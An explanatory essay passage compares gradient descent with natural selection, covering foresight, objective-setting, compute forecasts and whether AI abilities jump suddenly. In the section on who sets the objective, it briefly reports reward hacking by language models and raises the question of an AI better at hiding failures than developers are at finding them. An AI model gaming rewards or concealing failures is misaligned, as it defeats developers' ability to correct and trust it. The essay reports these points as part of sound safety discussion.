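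Yudkowsky and Soares also use the larger capacity to explain why language models could seem shallow in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four steps each, so it can do only about 500 steps in sequence before producing each token. Their "wild guess" is that, with so many weights and so few steps, the model mostly learned a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns. In August 2025 they acknowledged that newer models seemed less shallow. They also mention an advantage of natural selection, which can try completely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent fills in a design that people have fixed.

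### Foresight

A gradient describes the loss only very near the current weights, although having a direction makes it seem to look ahead. In the four-weight network from the first section, subtracting 0.1 times the gradient lowered the loss from 4.5 to 0.72. Subtracting 0.4 times the gradient instead moves the output from 0 to 7.2, far past the target of 3, and raises the loss to 8.82. Extrapolating from the gradient alone would give a fall of 21.6, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero.

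Each entry of the gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Suppose a network's output is w₁ × w₂, its target is 1, and both weights are 0. Raising either weight alone leaves the output at 0, so both gradient entries are 0 and gradient descent never changes the weights. But raising both weights to 0.1 raises the output to 0.01 and lowers the loss. About half of all random mutations would also lower the loss, since they move both weights up or both down. Random starting weights usually keep real training away from such points, but the example shows that the gradient doesn't always indicate where improvements are.

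Neither gradient descent nor natural selection has the foresight of an engineer, who can predict how a bridge will behave in a storm before it is built, even if no earlier bridge has faced such a storm. Gradient descent can't make a network worse now in order to make it better later, and the gradient doesn't describe how the network will behave on inputs outside the training data. Similarly, the benefits a mutation might make possible a thousand generations from now can't help it spread today.

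The two sides can both be right about whether gradient descent is blind, because they mean different things by the word. Gradient descent uses the direction of the error, so it isn't blind in Donald Campbell's strict sense, but it is blind in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense because it involves no understanding of the network it produces.

### Who sets the objective

In AI training, people choose the data, the loss and the rewards, and they can change them when they dislike the result. Nobody chose a target for natural selection. Some variants left more copies than others, and biologists later named the measure of this success inclusive genetic fitness. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, therefore compare AI development to domestication under intelligent planning and argue that it isn't truly Darwinian selection.

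Training differs in kind from natural selection because it includes people who can look ahead and set the objective. This difference doesn't come from the gradient, since a farmer who breeds cattle and a researcher who uses a genetic algorithm also set objectives, without gradients.

Choosing the objective also creates a problem that natural selection doesn't have. An organism can't benefit from offspring it never had, because the offspring themselves spread its genes. A developer has to measure what she wants, which leaves room for reward hacking. For example, some language models learned to produce meaningless symbols when only short answers earned a reward. Doomimir makes the same point about language models that seem helpful, saying that developers trained them to seem good.

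People can notice such failures and correct them, as they did with the aggressive hens. One of the main open questions in AI safety is whether this works for an AI that is better at hiding failures than its developers are at finding them, and that question cannot be settled by studying the hens or human evolution.

### Forecasting how much computation AI needs

AI forecasters have also used the amount of computation in evolution as a reference point. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. One of her estimates used the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons appeared. She reasoned that a search of that size had produced human intelligence once, so repeating it on computers should be enough to do so again.

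The comparisons between gradient descent and evolutionary search make this estimate a poor guide to how much computation is required. If gradient descent needs much less computation for the same improvement, the evolutionary total is at best an upper limit. How much lower the real figure is remains hard to say, because the ratio between the two methods varies by task. Evolution strategies would have needed about 90,000 times as many forward passes as gradient descent to reach nearly the same accuracy on the digit classifier, but the two methods were about level for fine-tuning language models. The ratio depends on how many directions in weight space matter for the task, which nobody knows for general intelligence.

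Even the upper limit on the computation needed is uncertain. Evolution tested organisms in the physical world, whereas a computer would have to simulate the environment too. On the other hand, selection mostly wasn't favouring intelligence, and language models can learn from text that intelligent people have already written.

Byrnes's view suggests that the computation in one human lifetime is a rough guide to how much a training run needs, while the computation in evolution is a guide to how much it takes to find a good design for the learner. Cotra also made an estimate from a single human lifetime. Researchers can find designs by reasoning and experiment, so on this view evolution's total is an even weaker guide to how much computation AI requires.

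### Smooth progress or sudden jumps

Gradient descent takes less computation than evolutionary search, but we can't infer from this whether abilities will improve gradually. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and some researchers similarly expect a trained AI system to suddenly become far more capable.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the sudden jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates per generation, while the genome gets the equivalent of one. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass knowledge to their children through speech and culture, learning began to accumulate and abilities grew rapidly. Gradient descent already stores every update in the same weights, so training has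 no similar point at which learning could suddenly start to accumulate.

This argument works well for weight updates during training, but less well for what a language model learns during a conversation, which the weights don't keep. If AI systems became able to pass on what they learn while working, or to improve their own training, that could remove a bottleneck, much as culture did for humans.

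Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress, with slightly weaker versions of each ability appearing first. He thinks the human case is misleading because natural selection wasn't optimizing for technology, so large gains could go unrealized for a long time, while AI developers constantly look for useful abilities. Yudkowsky sees the human case as evidence that a modest change in design can greatly change what a mind can do.

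Small, steady weight updates don't show whether a model improves gradually or abruptly, because the same improvement can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Accuracy per step can therefore improve steadily while the completion rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly.
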